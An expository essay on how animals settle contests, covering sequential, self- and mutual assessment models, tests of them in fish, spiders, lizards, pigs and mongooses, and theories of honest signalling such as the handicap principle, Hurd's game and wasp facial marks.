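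Daigle asked what the fish could be learning in each phase. He weighed his males, timed their reactions to an aggressive fish, and measured their stamina and top speed by making them swim against a current, then staged fights between them. Across all the fights, winners and losers differed significantly only in weight. But when he sorted the fights by how they ended, winners were heavier in fights that ended during tail beating and faster in fights that ended during mouth wrestling. He concluded that the fish assess body size early on and physical performance later.

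If Daigle is right, the fish differ somewhat from the animals in the game, which measure a single quantity more and more precisely. Each phase of the fish's contest would reveal something new, so a small, fast male could have good reason to continue after losing the size comparison.

A simpler explanation, however, is that a faster fish may win a wrestling match because speed or power helps it wrestle, whether or not its opponent assesses anything. If pairs that differ greatly in weight mostly stop at tail beating, the pairs that go on to wrestle will be similar in weight, so weight can hardly predict the winner and some other quality must. To show that the loser was responding to its rival's speed, an experimenter would have to change what the loser could learn about that speed without changing how hard the rival fought.

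The prediction of constant rates within a phase fits some other species less well. Briffa and Elwood cite a 2005 study of fallow deer by Jennings and colleagues, in which bucks jumped forward and clashed antlers less often as a fight went on. Fatigue, which the simple game leaves out, could explain this decline. House crickets fight in distinct phases that take increasing energy, but they sometimes return to milder tactics. According to Leimar and McNamara, some species have no clear phases, and theorists have not settled when and why contests should have them.

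### Spiders that fight to the death

Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, sometimes to the death. The webs are hard to find, so a male who leaves one may not find another. In a study Steven Austad published in 1983, contests were short when the males differed greatly in size and much longer when they were closely matched.

In 1991 Leimar, Austad and Enquist studied contests between male spiders over webs, using a version of the sequential assessment game in which fighting can cause injuries. A contest ends when one male's estimate of his relative strength falls below a threshold and he leaves, or when he is fatally injured first. When the web is worth a great deal compared with the male's other prospects, the threshold should be very low. A losing male then stays through many dangerous rounds and may die before he has learned enough to leave.

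According to Leimar and McNamara, the three biologists successfully fitted this version to data on the spiders, including whether a contest ended in death or retreat. This result is important for the theory because it means a single rule could produce both peaceful and deadly endings, so the animals would not need separate strategies for ritual contests and killing.

But Leimar and colleagues made the model match the spiders' behaviour by adjusting quantities such as the error in a reading and what a male loses by fighting a round. A model with several adjustable numbers can sometimes match data for the wrong reasons. A harder test would be to fit the numbers to one set of fights and then use them to predict the length and outcome of others, in which the males were larger or the web was worth less.

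### Lizards that should have left sooner

Green anoles are small lizards whose males fight over territories that contain females. In *Assessment in contests of male lizards (Anolis carolinensis)*, Jenssen, DeCourcy and Congdon (2005) staged contests between ten pairs of males of nearly equal size and ten pairs of clearly different size. The males in the mismatched pairs differed by about 5 millimetres in body length, which was about 60 millimetres, and by about a fifth of their average weight.

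The experimenters were careful to keep everything else equal. Each pair of males lived in a large box with a partition across the middle. Each male had a female in his half, and both halves had the same branches and plants. After four to seven days, when both males were behaving like territory owners, the experimenters removed the partition and let them compete.

The contests had the phases the model predicts. The males signalled from a distance, then approached, then circled each other at close range. If neither retreated, they usually opened their mouths, sparred and locked jaws, each trying to wrestle the other off his perch. They bobbed their heads more often in each successive phase, and both males in a pair tended to use the same signals at similar rates. The larger male won eight of the ten mismatched contests, the smaller won one, and one was a stalemate.

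Other predictions failed. Neither the matched nor the mismatched group showed a significant relationship between the difference in size and the length of the contest. This may not mean much, because only nine contests in each group had a winner, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. A more troubling result is that mismatched pairs took longer than matched ones, when the game predicts the reverse. Adding together the average lengths of the three phases gives about 22 minutes for mismatched pairs and 16 minutes for matched ones. Only the middle phase differed significantly, but it was about twice as long in the mismatched pairs.

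The smaller males also behaved as if they had not noticed their disadvantage. In seven of the nine mismatched contests that had a winner, it was the smaller male who entered the other's half, and he won only one of those seven. At close range, smaller males signalled at least as much as their larger opponents, and they retreated no sooner than males in matched pairs. None of the twelve measures of signalling that the experimenters analyzed predicted who would win, even in the last phase, when a loser should have had plenty of evidence that he was weaker.

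One piece of evidence for assessment is that, at intermediate distance, matched males spent more of their time side-on to each other than mismatched males did. Jenssen and colleagues note that this would be expected if closely matched rivals need longer to compare themselves. They still concluded that the contests reasonably fit a sequential assessment game with fixed phases. That seems generous, since the game fails to explain the losers' decisions in these contests, and a contest can have phases without the loser using them to decide when to leave.

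Perhaps the smaller males did know they were likely to lose, but fought anyway. In the wild, large male anoles control about three females each, while around two thirds of adult males have access to few or none. Under the threshold formula from the previous section, a fight with a 10% chance of winning is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than nine times what the loser stands to lose. That could be true for a male who already has a territory and a female, and who may never get another. Jenssen and colleagues point to the "Napoleon complex" model, in which smaller males start fights that they usually lose.

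## Do animals compare strength or simply wear each other out?

The small anoles that kept fighting larger males may not have been measuring the difference in size. In what biologists call *self-assessment*, an animal decides when to quit by how much effort or injury it can tolerate, without information about its rival's ability. The weaker animal usually tolerates less and leaves first, so the stronger one usually wins, as it would in the sequential assessment game, even though neither has compared itself with the other.

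### Three ways to reach a limit

The simplest model of this kind is a war of attrition in which each animal has a private limit that depends on its own condition. Suppose one animal can use up to 60 units of energy and its rival up to 90, and each uses 10 a minute. The first gives up after six minutes, when both have used 60 units. The winner would have used the same amount if its limit had been 900.

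In the energetic war of attrition, a model Payne and Pagel published in 1996, an animal is worn down by the energy it puts into its own behaviour. If it displays twice as hard, it reaches its limit in half the time, but nothing its rival does wears it down. That assumption may be realistic for two butterflies circling each other in the air, but hardly for two stags.

In Payne's cumulative assessment model of 1998, an animal gives up when the damage from its rival and the strain of its own effort together reach the limit of what it can bear. Suppose that limit is 20 units, and the animal's own effort uses up one unit a minute. A rival that does one unit of damage a minute will drive it away after ten minutes, while a rival that does four will drive it away after four minutes. The animal gives up sooner against the stronger rival because it gets hurt faster, and it doesn't have to know that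 the rival is stronger. Biologists count this as self-assessment too, since the animal leaves at its own limit, but they reserve the term *pure self-assessment* for models in which the rival does no damage.

### Why short mismatches prove little

Contests between unequal rivals tend to be shorter, and researchers used to take this to show that the animals were assessing each other, as Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*. Taylor and Elwood showed in *The mismeasure of animal contests* (2003) that the same pattern appears when neither animal assesses its rival.

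Five invented fish, weighing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 grams, are enough to see why. Each gives up after two minutes for every gram of its own weight, so the lighter fish always loses. If every fish meets every other once, there are ten contests:

| Difference in weight | Weight of the loser | Length of the contests (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 1, 2, 3 or 4 g | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
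| 2 g | 1, 2 or 3 g | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 3 g | 1 or 2 g | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 4 g | 1 g | 2 | 2 |

The average contest shortens from five minutes to two as the weight difference grows, even though no fish knows anything about its opponent. This happens because a difference of 4 grams is possible only when the loser is the smallest fish, which gives up soonest. Heavy losers, which hold out longest, occur only in contests between fish of similar weight.

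This undermines much of the older evidence. According to Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, most earlier studies that supported mutual assessment used analyses that could not distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, the dwarf cichlids that fought longer when closer in weight could have been following the same rule as the invented fish.

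### Separating winners from losers

Taylor and Elwood recommended relating contest length separately to the loser's ability and the winner's ability. All the models predict that stronger losers hold out longer, so researchers need the result for winners to tell the models apart.

Among the invented fish, contests last on average two minutes longer for every extra gram of the loser's weight, and one minute longer for every extra gram of the winner's. The winner's weight has this effect only because heavier winners can beat heavier losers, which hold out longer. A 5-gram winner, unlike a 2-gram one, may have beaten a 4-gram fish. Suppose instead that the fish do compare themselves with their opponents, and a contest lasts ten minutes minus two for every gram of difference between them. Heavier losers still hold out longer, but each extra gram on the winner now shortens the average contest by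 one minute, because the loser recognizes a much heavier opponent sooner.

If contests were shorter when the winner was stronger, that would count against pure self-assessment. It would fit cumulative assessment just as well as mutual assessment, though, because a stronger winner also does damage faster. Camerlink and colleagues explain that to tell cumulative and mutual assessment apart, researchers have to look at evenly matched pairs and test whether two strong animals fight for longer than two weak ones.

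| How the animals decide | With a stronger loser, contests are | With a stronger winner, contests are | Two strong equals fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-assessment | longer | slightly longer or no different | longer than two weak equals |
| Cumulative assessment | longer | shorter | longer than two weak equals |
| Mutual assessment | longer | shorter | about as long as two weak equals |

The dung flies described earlier fit the last row, because struggles between two small males lasted about as long as those between two large ones. But comparing evenly matched pairs isn't always reliable. If a large animal can bear twice as much damage as a small one but also inflicts it twice as fast, and damage is the main reason animals give up, two large cumulative assessors will last no longer than two small ones.

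The way a fight develops should provide further evidence of whether animals compare strength. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025) treats a consistent move from milder to more demanding phases as a prediction of the sequential assessment game alone, whereas cumulative assessment also allows animals to return to milder behaviour. Yet the study found such escalation in 20 of 22 species that fight with weapons, and as a group those species showed the pattern of contest lengths that fits self-assessment. Either the contest lengths are misleading, or animals that don't compare themselves with their opponents also escalate.

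### Animals that do both

Some animals seem to switch assessment methods during a contest. Camerlink and colleagues cite Hsu and colleagues (2008), who found that killifish used mutual assessment while displaying and self-assessment once the contest escalated. An analysis of the whole contest would mix the two.

In 2019, Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa published a further critique, *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, which points out that individuals within one population may also differ in how they assess. The invented fish show how much this matters. Suppose they settle half of their contests by their own limits and half by comparison:

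| How the fish decide | Change in length per extra gram of loser | Change in length per extra gram of winner |
|---|---|---|
| By their own limits | +2 minutes | +1 minute |
| By comparison | +1 minute | −1 minute |
| Half of the contests each way | +1.5 minutes | 0 |

In the mixed population, heavier losers hold out longer and the winner's weight appears to make no difference. Researchers would normally interpret that as pure self-assessment, even though comparison settled half of the contests. Analysing both weights together reduces this problem. Among losers of the same weight, each extra gram the winner weighs shortens contests by an average of one minute in the mixed population, but has no effect when all the fish follow their own limits.

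### What the pooled studies found

Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto pooled the available tests in a 2019 meta-analysis and found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment. Massote and colleagues counted 174 effect sizes from 36 species in its database, taken from studies published between 2004 and 2019. Each effect size measures how closely contest length correlated with a trait of the winners or losers, such as body size.

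Massote and colleagues used this database to ask why species differ. A loser that relies on self-assessment persists to its limit in every contest, however hopeless, and the harm adds up over a lifetime. They therefore expected animals with dangerous weapons to compare themselves with their rivals and leave early, and animals whose contests do little harm to manage without comparison. They kept only traits that had influenced who won, and added newer studies. This gave them 80 effect sizes, half for winners and half for losers, again from 36 species. Rivals used weapons on each other in 22 of the species, and fought without weapons or only displayed in the other 14.

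The results contradicted the prediction. In species with weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect, as expected under pure self-assessment. In species without weapons, the average effects of the loser's and the winner's strength did not differ reliably from zero. Individually, five of these species fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

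Massote and colleagues suspect that what the animals stand to gain explains this better than the toll of fighting. Weapons may evolve in species like the fig wasps, in which losers have little chance to breed and so little reason to retreat, even from a stronger rival. It may also be too hard to judge an opponent while grappling with it. Or animals with large weapons may be better at withstanding a rival's attacks. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with stronger claws also have tougher shells on their claws, where rivals grip each other.

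The two meta-analyses don't independently confirm each other, because 72 of the 80 effect sizes in the later one came from the earlier database. The effect sizes also varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 13% of the variation. More importantly, Massote and colleagues averaged separate correlations for winners and losers, so their result could have the same problem as the mixed population of fish. An average near zero for winners could mean that hardly any armed species compare strength, or that some do and others don't. It is evidence against most of them comparing strength, because the average should then have been negative.

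### Calls that cannot wound

Contests without physical contact make it easier to rule out cumulative assessment, because the rivals cannot injure each other. In *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* (2017), Benítez, Pappano and colleagues studied the loud calls of geladas, large ground-living monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands. A "leader" male guards a group of females, and bachelor males gain access to them mainly by defeating him. Leaders provoke bachelors into chasing them and end the chase with a series of loud calls. Strong males call more times in a row and at a lower pitch.

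The experimenters hid a loudspeaker about 29 metres away and played calls to 20 leaders, 20 bachelors and 20 females. Each animal heard one high-quality series and one low-quality series, five minutes apart. Bachelors were more likely to approach the low-quality caller, often with threats, and responded to him for about 11 seconds longer than to the high-quality caller. Leaders rarely approached either caller but looked longer towards the high-quality one. Females did not distinguish between the two.

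This is good evidence that males can hear how strong a stranger is, but weaker evidence that they compare him with themselves. A bachelor is looking for a leader he can depose, while leaders pose no threat to one another, so the two kinds of male might respond differently even if neither considered his own strength. More direct evidence comes from 11 leaders whose own calls the researchers had recorded, among whom males with better calls attended longer to the high-quality caller (rank correlation 0.75). In 291 natural displays, males were also more likely to call alongside males whose calls were similar in quality to their own. Both results suggest comparison, but in the playback experiment no male had to decide when to give up a contest.

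Clear evidence of mutual assessment in actual contests is scarce. Camerlink and colleagues single out Schnell and colleagues' 2015 study of male giant Australian cuttlefish as a comprehensive example. Massote and colleagues mention mantis shrimps, which appear to assess each other despite having some of the more dangerous weapons in the animal kingdom.

### Does experience teach animals to compare?

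Animals may need practice to judge their own strength against a stranger's. Camerlink and colleagues tested this with 316 domestic pigs that had grown up with their own litters. At ten weeks old, each pig met an unfamiliar opponent that was either within 5% of its own weight or more than 20% heavier or lighter. Two weeks later, just over half of the pigs joined new groups containing four strangers each. They fought a great deal and had an average of 124 skin wounds afterwards, compared with 7 for pigs that stayed with their siblings. At 13 weeks, every pig met another unfamiliar opponent.

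The experimenters expected the pigs with the most fighting experience to be the best at comparing their strength with an opponent's. Instead, only pigs that had been through one earlier contest and no group fighting showed signs of mutual assessment. Before they began to fight, their contests lasted longer when the loser was heavier and ended sooner when the winner was heavier, but this pattern disappeared once fighting started. In the first contests, and among the pigs that had fought in groups, heavier losers inflicted more wounds on the winner, while the winner's weight made no difference, which suggests self-assessment.

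The evidence for comparison is thin, however. Camerlink and colleagues estimated the effects of winners' and losers' weight on five measures of cost in three sets of contests, a total of thirty effects. Six were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance. The case for mutual assessment rests on two of the six, neither strong (p = 0.02 and 0.03).

The pigs fought less in their second contests. In the first, 39% of unequal pairs and 37% of matched pairs settled without a fight. In the second, 73% of unequal pairs without group experience and 74% of those with it did so, compared with 56% and 45% of matched pairs. One contest may have taught the pigs to recognize a heavier opponent, but they were also three weeks older, and the lighter pig in an unequal pair is likely to be light overall, with a low limit of its own.

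Weller and colleagues studied a gentler kind of experience by counting how often piglets play-fought before weaning. At eight weeks, they staged 19 contests between pairs that had played a lot and 19 between pairs that had played little. They measured each contest's severity by combining its length, skin wounds, and changes in blood sugar and lactate, a product of hard exercise. Among the pigs that had played a lot, severity rose with the loser's weight and, less steeply, with the winner's, as pure self-assessment predicts. Among those that had played little, contests were less severe when the loser was heavier, which neither model predicts. The heavier pig tended to win only in pairs that had played a lot.

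Weller and colleagues suggest that play teaches a pig how strong it is, both in absolute terms and compared with pigs in general. A pig that knows this may have less need to study each new opponent. The idea is tentative, because each group had only 19 pairs and dominant, well-fed piglets may simply play more. But it would explain why experience seems to make pigs rely more on self-assessment, not less.

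### Judging rivals without comparing

An animal might instead pay attention only to its rivals. In *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, Green, Kelley and Caves (2025) placed male green swordtails in a tank with a live female in a clear cylinder. Screens at either end showed two animated males of different sizes. The experiment used 26 males and seven pairs of animations, and produced 330 usable trials.

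Green and colleagues compared seven statistical models of how long a male spent near the larger rival. The best one used only the average size of the two rivals. When the rivals were larger on average, the male kept away from the larger one and spent more time near the female. Models based on the male's own size, or on his size relative to the larger rival's, did worse than a model that ignored size.

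So the swordtails responded to the size of their rivals but showed no sign of comparing it with their own. However, the best model was not overwhelmingly better than the one that left out size, and the animated males could neither fight back nor give up. An earlier study of fights between two real males of the same species supported mutual assessment. Guarding a female from two rivals may be a different problem from deciding when to leave a fight with one.

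### Mongoose groups that know their own numbers

Group fights are another test because researchers can count the fighters. Banded mongooses in Uganda live in groups of roughly 10 to 30 adults, which fight over territory, food and females. These fights cause at least 10% of adult deaths with a known cause. When two groups meet, they may only give war cries, form battle lines and chase each other, or they may go on to bite and wrestle. The group with more adult males usually has the advantage.

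In *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025) examined records of 633 contests between groups over 21 years. Their main analysis used the 253 contests with enough information to test what made a contest turn physical. Physical fighting was more likely when the losing group had more adult males, and an increase of one standard deviation in that number multiplied the odds by about 1.7. The number of males in the winning group had no significant effect.

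The lack of an effect is fairly informative here, although such a result is often weak evidence. If losing groups compared themselves with their opponents, a physical fight should have been clearly less likely when the winning group was larger. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, and its margin of error allows only a small effect in the predicted direction. Rayner and colleagues also analysed the numbers of both groups together, which avoids the worst of the problem with mixed populations.

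They suggest that a group can learn its own strength over months but has little time to judge its opponents before a fight. However, the field notes did not always record which side escalated, so the analysis assumes that both sides took part in the decision. Mongooses also do not fit the classical models of pure self-assessment, which do not allow for biting. Rayner and colleagues cite a count in which 34 of the 36 species with evidence for self-assessment broke assumptions of this kind.

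### Two ends of a range

Sorting species into two kinds may be a mistake if animals can assess their own strength, their rival's or some of both. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* (Haluts, Jordan and Gov, 2023) proposed a model in which pure self-assessment and pure mutual assessment are two settings of the same formula. The model treats rivals like particles that attract and repel each other. At a distance they avoid each other, unless a prize draws them together. Once they are close enough, attraction takes over and holds them in a contest until one gets away.

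How strongly an animal is drawn into the fight depends on

m^s × (m/M)^q,

where m is its own strength and M is its rival's, both measured against a typical member of the population. The exponents s and q set how much weight the animal gives to its own strength and to the comparison. A similar expression determines how strongly the rival repels it. Take an animal of strength 1 that faces a rival of strength 4:

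- With s = 1 and q = 0, the result is 1, and would be 1 against any rival.
- With s = 0 and q = 1, it is ¼, because only the ratio counts.
- With s = ½ and q = ½, it is ½, so the rival's strength reduces the attraction, but by less.

In simulations, the model reproduced the standard predictions. With pure self-assessment, two evenly matched strong animals stayed in a contest longer than two evenly matched weak ones. With pure mutual assessment, the length of a contest depended only on the ratio of the animals' strengths. The same trends appeared whether or not fighting wore the animals down. Taylor and Elwood's test may therefore show whose strength affects the length of a contest but not how, so a species can appear to self-assess even if none of its animals ever reaches the limit of what it can endure.

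Haluts and colleagues suggest estimating the forces from the tracked movements of real animals, which would provide much more data than a single duration for each contest. When they tested the method on 30 simulated contests, they recovered the forces fairly accurately. However, the model leaves out cumulative assessment, and its formula can describe almost any mixture of assessment strategies, so researchers will need such detailed data to show whether it is wrong.

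### Do the rivals agree on who would win?

If displays let a weaker stag see that he would lose, the two stags have in effect agreed on the winner before fighting. With self-assessment, each stag stays until he reaches his own limit, so the one with the lower limit leaves first, even if neither expected it. The stronger animal can usually win and the weaker one usually escape serious injury in either case, so this pattern doesn't establish that they agreed.

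If rivals compare strength, anything that makes strength easier to see should shorten contests by helping the weaker animal leave sooner. If each animal gives up only when it reaches its own limit, clearer displays would not shorten contests, which would happen only if the animals were willing to put less effort into winning the prize.

The evidence that animals compare strength is better for displays than for fights. Male geladas responded to the strength of callers they could not see, and killifish and some of the pigs appeared to compare themselves with rivals before a fight but not during it. Rivals that separate after displaying may well have agreed on who would win. Those that go on to fight may continue until they reach their own limits, whatever they learned about each other earlier.

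An animal that knows only its own strength can still have a rough idea of its chances. A pig that has beaten most of its playmates has some reason to expect to beat a stranger. But if two such pigs meet, each has the same reason to expect to win. Groups of the mongooses seem to have the same problem, since a group with many males is more likely to fight physically even when it loses.

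## What keeps a display of strength honest?

Rivals can learn from a display who is stronger only if weak animals don't copy it, but weak animals seem to benefit from copying it. If stags left whenever they heard a deep roar, a weak stag that could roar deeply would keep his hinds without a fight, so selection would spread the deep roar. Eventually all stags would roar deeply, whether weak or strong. Rivals could then no longer judge strength by a deep roar, and stags that ignored it would do better than stags that left.

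Biologists call a signal honest if it is usually accurate, whatever the animal intends. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, recalls that early game theorists knew some disadvantage had to outweigh the gain from bluffing, but could not reasonably explain where it came from. Biologists have since proposed several explanations.

### Signals an animal cannot fake

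An *index signal* is one that an animal cannot fake, because it depends physically on the quality it shows. The croak of the common toad is a well-known example, since large toads have deeper croaks than small ones. A male holds on to a female's back while other males try to push him off. In an experiment published in 1978, Nick Davies and Tim Halliday silenced some of these males and played recorded croaks when a rival approached. Rivals attacked less when the croaks were deep. They also attacked large silenced males less than small ones, whichever croak they heard, so they were not relying on the croak alone.

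Rivals may not use a signal even when it is physically linked to body size. In male bullfrogs, pitch is strongly related to body size and fighting ability, yet males do not respond differently to high and low calls, according to *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?* (Garcia, Charlton and colleagues, 2013).

In red deer, stamina was the first proposed link between roaring and fighting ability. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon observed rutting stags on the island of Rum over four seasons and played them recorded roars. They concluded in 1979 that stags use roaring contests to judge each other's fighting ability when neither is obviously larger.

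Clutton-Brock and Albon argued that a weak or exhausted stag cannot keep roaring several times a minute, day and night. Stags don't feed during the rut, and their roars become quieter and less frequent as they tire. Fighting takes the same strength, since stags lock antlers and push. The researchers could not tell which feature of the roaring mattered to a rival, such as the average rate, the highest rate or the number of roars in a bout. A tired stag might still manage a short burst, so a rival probably learns more from a long exchange than from a few roars.

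Fallow bucks stop eating during the rut and can call up to 3,000 times an hour. Benjamin Pitcher played recorded calls to bucks in an English park, as Goldman describes in *Bucks Groan Loud and Fast to Get the Girl*. The bucks could tell calls recorded early in the season from those recorded later, when the callers were worn out. A buck can apparently hear when a rival is tired, which would help him choose when to challenge.

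A roar also contains information about body size. The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate and set the pitch. The sound then passes through the throat and mouth, which strengthen certain frequencies, called resonances or formants. The longer this passage is, the lower and closer together its resonances are. The resonances of a simple tube closed at one end are c/2L apart, where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. If c is 350 metres a second, the resonances are 250 Hz apart in a 70-centimetre tube and about 219 Hz apart in an 80-centimetre tube.

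Roaring stags make themselves sound larger by pulling the larynx down towards the breastbone, which lengthens the vocal tract. Fallow bucks do the same, and *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration* reports that they lengthen the tract by 52% on average. The larynx can't go below the breastbone, so once every male pulls it down as far as it will go, the lowest resonances depend on body size again, and a male who doesn't exaggerate sounds smaller than he is.

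In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues altered the resonances of recorded roars to imitate callers of different sizes, then played them to stags. When the resonances were lower, as in a larger caller, the stags paid more attention, replied with more roars, and lengthened their own vocal tracts further in those replies. This is good evidence that stags hear the difference. But they answered the larger-sounding callers more vigorously instead of leaving, so the experiment doesn't establish that a low roar makes a rival give up.

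Garcia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on pitch, which is unrelated to body weight in adult stags. They played four versions of the same roars, with median pitches from 70 to 160 Hz, to each of eight stags in London's Richmond Park. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials, roared back in 30 and walked towards it in 16, but pitch had no significant effect on any of these responses. Eight stags are too few to rule out a small effect, but together the two experiments suggest that stags respond to the part of a roar that depends on size and ignore pitch, which doesn't. A stag cannot disguise his size the way a state can hide or exaggerate the size of its army.

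### Does an honest display have to be costly?

Any animal can perform other kinds of display, so something else must stop weak animals from using them. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that these displays are honest because they are wasteful. According to *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), he argued that elaborate male ornaments reduce survival, and that males demonstrate their quality to females by bearing this handicap. By the same reasoning, an animal that wastes energy on a display during a contest shows that it has energy to spare. Biologists call a signal a *handicap signal* if they think it is honest because it harms a weak sender more, or benefits it less, than a strong one.

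Alan Grafen gave the idea a mathematical form in 1990. In his model, animals choose how much to display, and a given increase in display costs a poor animal more than a good one. A much simpler version shows how this can keep them honest. Let an animal of true quality q pay a/q for a display of size a, and let it gain r if others take it for an animal of quality r. Suppose animals of each quality q display at size q²/2, and others judge them accordingly. An animal that displays as if its quality were r then gets

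r − r²/(2q),

which is highest when r = q, so every animal does best to display honestly. For two animals the payoffs are:

| | Displays as quality 1 | Displays as quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| an animal of quality 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| an animal of quality 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

The better animal loses 1 from its honest display and the poorer one loses 0.5. The better animal can display more because it loses half as much per unit of display.

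Penn and Számadó call the handicap principle erroneous. They and their colleagues argue that honesty depends on the trade-off facing a would-be cheat, meaning what it would gain from a false signal compared with what it would lose. This is the argument of Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. What honest animals pay doesn't matter, provided it is less than they gain. If a convincing display of strength is worth 3, for example:

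| Cost to a strong animal | Cost to a weak animal | Which animals gain by displaying? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | only strong ones |
| 0 | 5 | only strong ones |
| 2 | 2.5 | both |

In the second case, the signal is honest and no animal loses anything by it, because strong animals can display without loss and weak ones don't display. Displaying could even benefit a strong animal, if it were useful in some other way. In the third case, every animal loses a lot by displaying, and the signal contains no information.

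*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested the two accounts in an experiment with people and, as its title indicates, supported trade-offs. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues note that researchers still often explain honest communication by the handicap hypothesis. The two sides are closer than the word "erroneous" suggests, since Grafen's model also needs the display to harm weak animals more than strong ones. But the disagreement affects how researchers should study real animals. If the critics are right, measuring the energy a strong animal uses in its display cannot establish why the display is honest. A researcher would have to find out what happens to a weak animal that gives the same display.

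### Cheap signals backed by retaliation

A *conventional signal* has no necessary physical link to strength and takes little or nothing to produce. A patch of dark feathers may be an example. In 1985 Magnus Enquist published a model in which such a signal can stay honest because of how rivals respond to it, even though it looks easy to fake. Hurd based his game on Enquist's.

In Hurd's game, half the animals are strong and half are weak. Each knows its own strength but not its rival's, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. Both signal "strong" or "weak" at the same moment. Honest animals then follow these rules:

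- If the rival claims the same strength, attack at once.
- If the rival claims to be stronger, flee.
- If the rival claims to be weaker, give it time to leave, and attack if it stays.

Write V for the value of the prize, C₀ for what a fight between equals costs each of them, and C₁ for the harm a weak animal suffers when a strong one attacks it. Among honest rivals, a weak animal can expect:

| A weak animal that | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival |
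|---|---|---|
| signals honestly | 0 | V/2 − C₀ |
| bluffs, then flees if the rival also signals "strong" | −C₁ | V |

It meets each kind of rival equally often, so bluffing doesn't pay if V − C₁ is less than V/2 − C₀. Rearranged, this gives

C₁ > V/2 + C₀.

Hurd's condition for an honest display is that the harm from a strong rival's attack (C₁) exceeds the harm from a fight between equals (C₀) by more than half the value of the prize (V), or V/2 < C₁ − C₀. He also assumes that C₀ is less than V/2, since otherwise equals would have no reason to fight.

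Suppose the contested resource is worth V = 4, two weak animals that fight each other lose C₀ = 1 each, and half of all opponents are strong. Honesty is then better than bluffing for a weak animal only if the harm a bluffer suffers from a strong opponent is greater than 3. If the harm is 5, honest weak animals average 0.5 and bluffers average −0.5. If it is 2, bluffers average 1, and the signal soon becomes worthless.

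A strong rival attacks a bluffer because it takes the bluffer for an equal, and an animal that hesitates in front of an equal gets hit first. The rival needs no separate motive to punish bluffing. However, the model assumes that a bluffer suffers the full harm even if it tries to flee. If a bluffer could always escape unhurt, it would lose nothing against strong rivals and take the whole prize from weak ones, so bluffing would always be worthwhile.

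The condition is also harder to satisfy when strong animals are rare, because a bluffer then seldom meets one. If a share s of the population is strong, the same calculation gives C₁ > (V/2 + C₀)(1 − s)/s. With one strong animal in five, the harm must exceed 12 instead of 3. Having more grades of strength makes the condition harder still to satisfy. With ten equally common grades, an animal of the lowest grade that passes for the highest takes the prize from animals in nine of the grades, and only those in the highest grade attack it. The harm from that attack must exceed 8.5V + C₀, or 35, to deter the bluff.

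Harm is most likely to be that large relative to the prize when the prize is small. Hurd was thinking of disputes such as those over a few seeds at a bird feeder, where one fast peck can do more harm than the food is worth. Badges that are easy to produce are less likely to keep animals honest when the prize is a season's breeding.

Hurd then added a cost to one of the signals and got a result that goes against Zahavi. A strong animal gains little from signalling its strength, because it could drive off a weak rival by force anyway. If fighting a weak rival would cost it 0.4, the signal saves it 0.4 in half of its meetings, so signalling is worth at most 0.2 to it on average. An honest weak animal averages 0.5 in the example above, so it would gain from a signal of *weakness* that cost less than 0.5. In this game, a costly signal is therefore more likely to mean "I am weak". Hurd limited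 his conclusion to contests in which both rivals value the prize equally and signal at the same time, so it doesn't obviously apply to roaring stags, who take turns and can adjust their efforts.

### Wasps with false marks

Females of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* may use such a conventional signal. According to *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, more aggressive wasps have broken patterns on the clypeus, a plate on the front of the face, while less aggressive ones have a single mark or none. *Benefits of insect colours* cites evidence that the marks predict which females become dominant. Making a little extra pigment probably takes very few of a wasp's resources, so the difficulty of producing broken marks is unlikely to explain why weak wasps don't all have them.

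The biologist Elizabeth Tibbetts and her colleagues tested whether rivals enforce honesty. They gave some weak wasps the facial marks of strong ones, then put them with rivals. The rivals were more aggressive toward these wasps than toward wasps whose marks matched their strength.

This is what Hurd's game predicts. The rivals may have detected a lie and punished it, or they may have attacked because the marks made a weak wasp look like a serious competitor. In the second case, a strong wasp with the same marks would provoke similar attacks but withstand them better. Under either explanation, a weak wasp would be worse off with false marks. The result may not hold everywhere, since *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) describes regional differences in these marks.

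### Mantis shrimps that bluff

Some animals bluff, but rivals still take their displays seriously. Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that live in cavities in shallow tropical water and compete for them. A threatened resident may spread its striking limbs and raise its head. This display normally gives some indication of its strength. *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations of a stomatopod crustacean* cites evidence that animals with darker spots on their striking limbs have more effective weapons, and that rivals respond to how dark the spots are.

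A mantis shrimp sheds its shell to grow and is in no condition to fight until the new one hardens. Newly moulted shrimp often display anyway when defending a cavity they live in. *Stomatopod Biology* reports that in experiments they bluffed more against intruders of the same size or smaller, and commonly abandoned the cavity to much larger ones. This selectiveness makes sense because a bluffer is far more likely to be injured or killed than an animal that leaves immediately.

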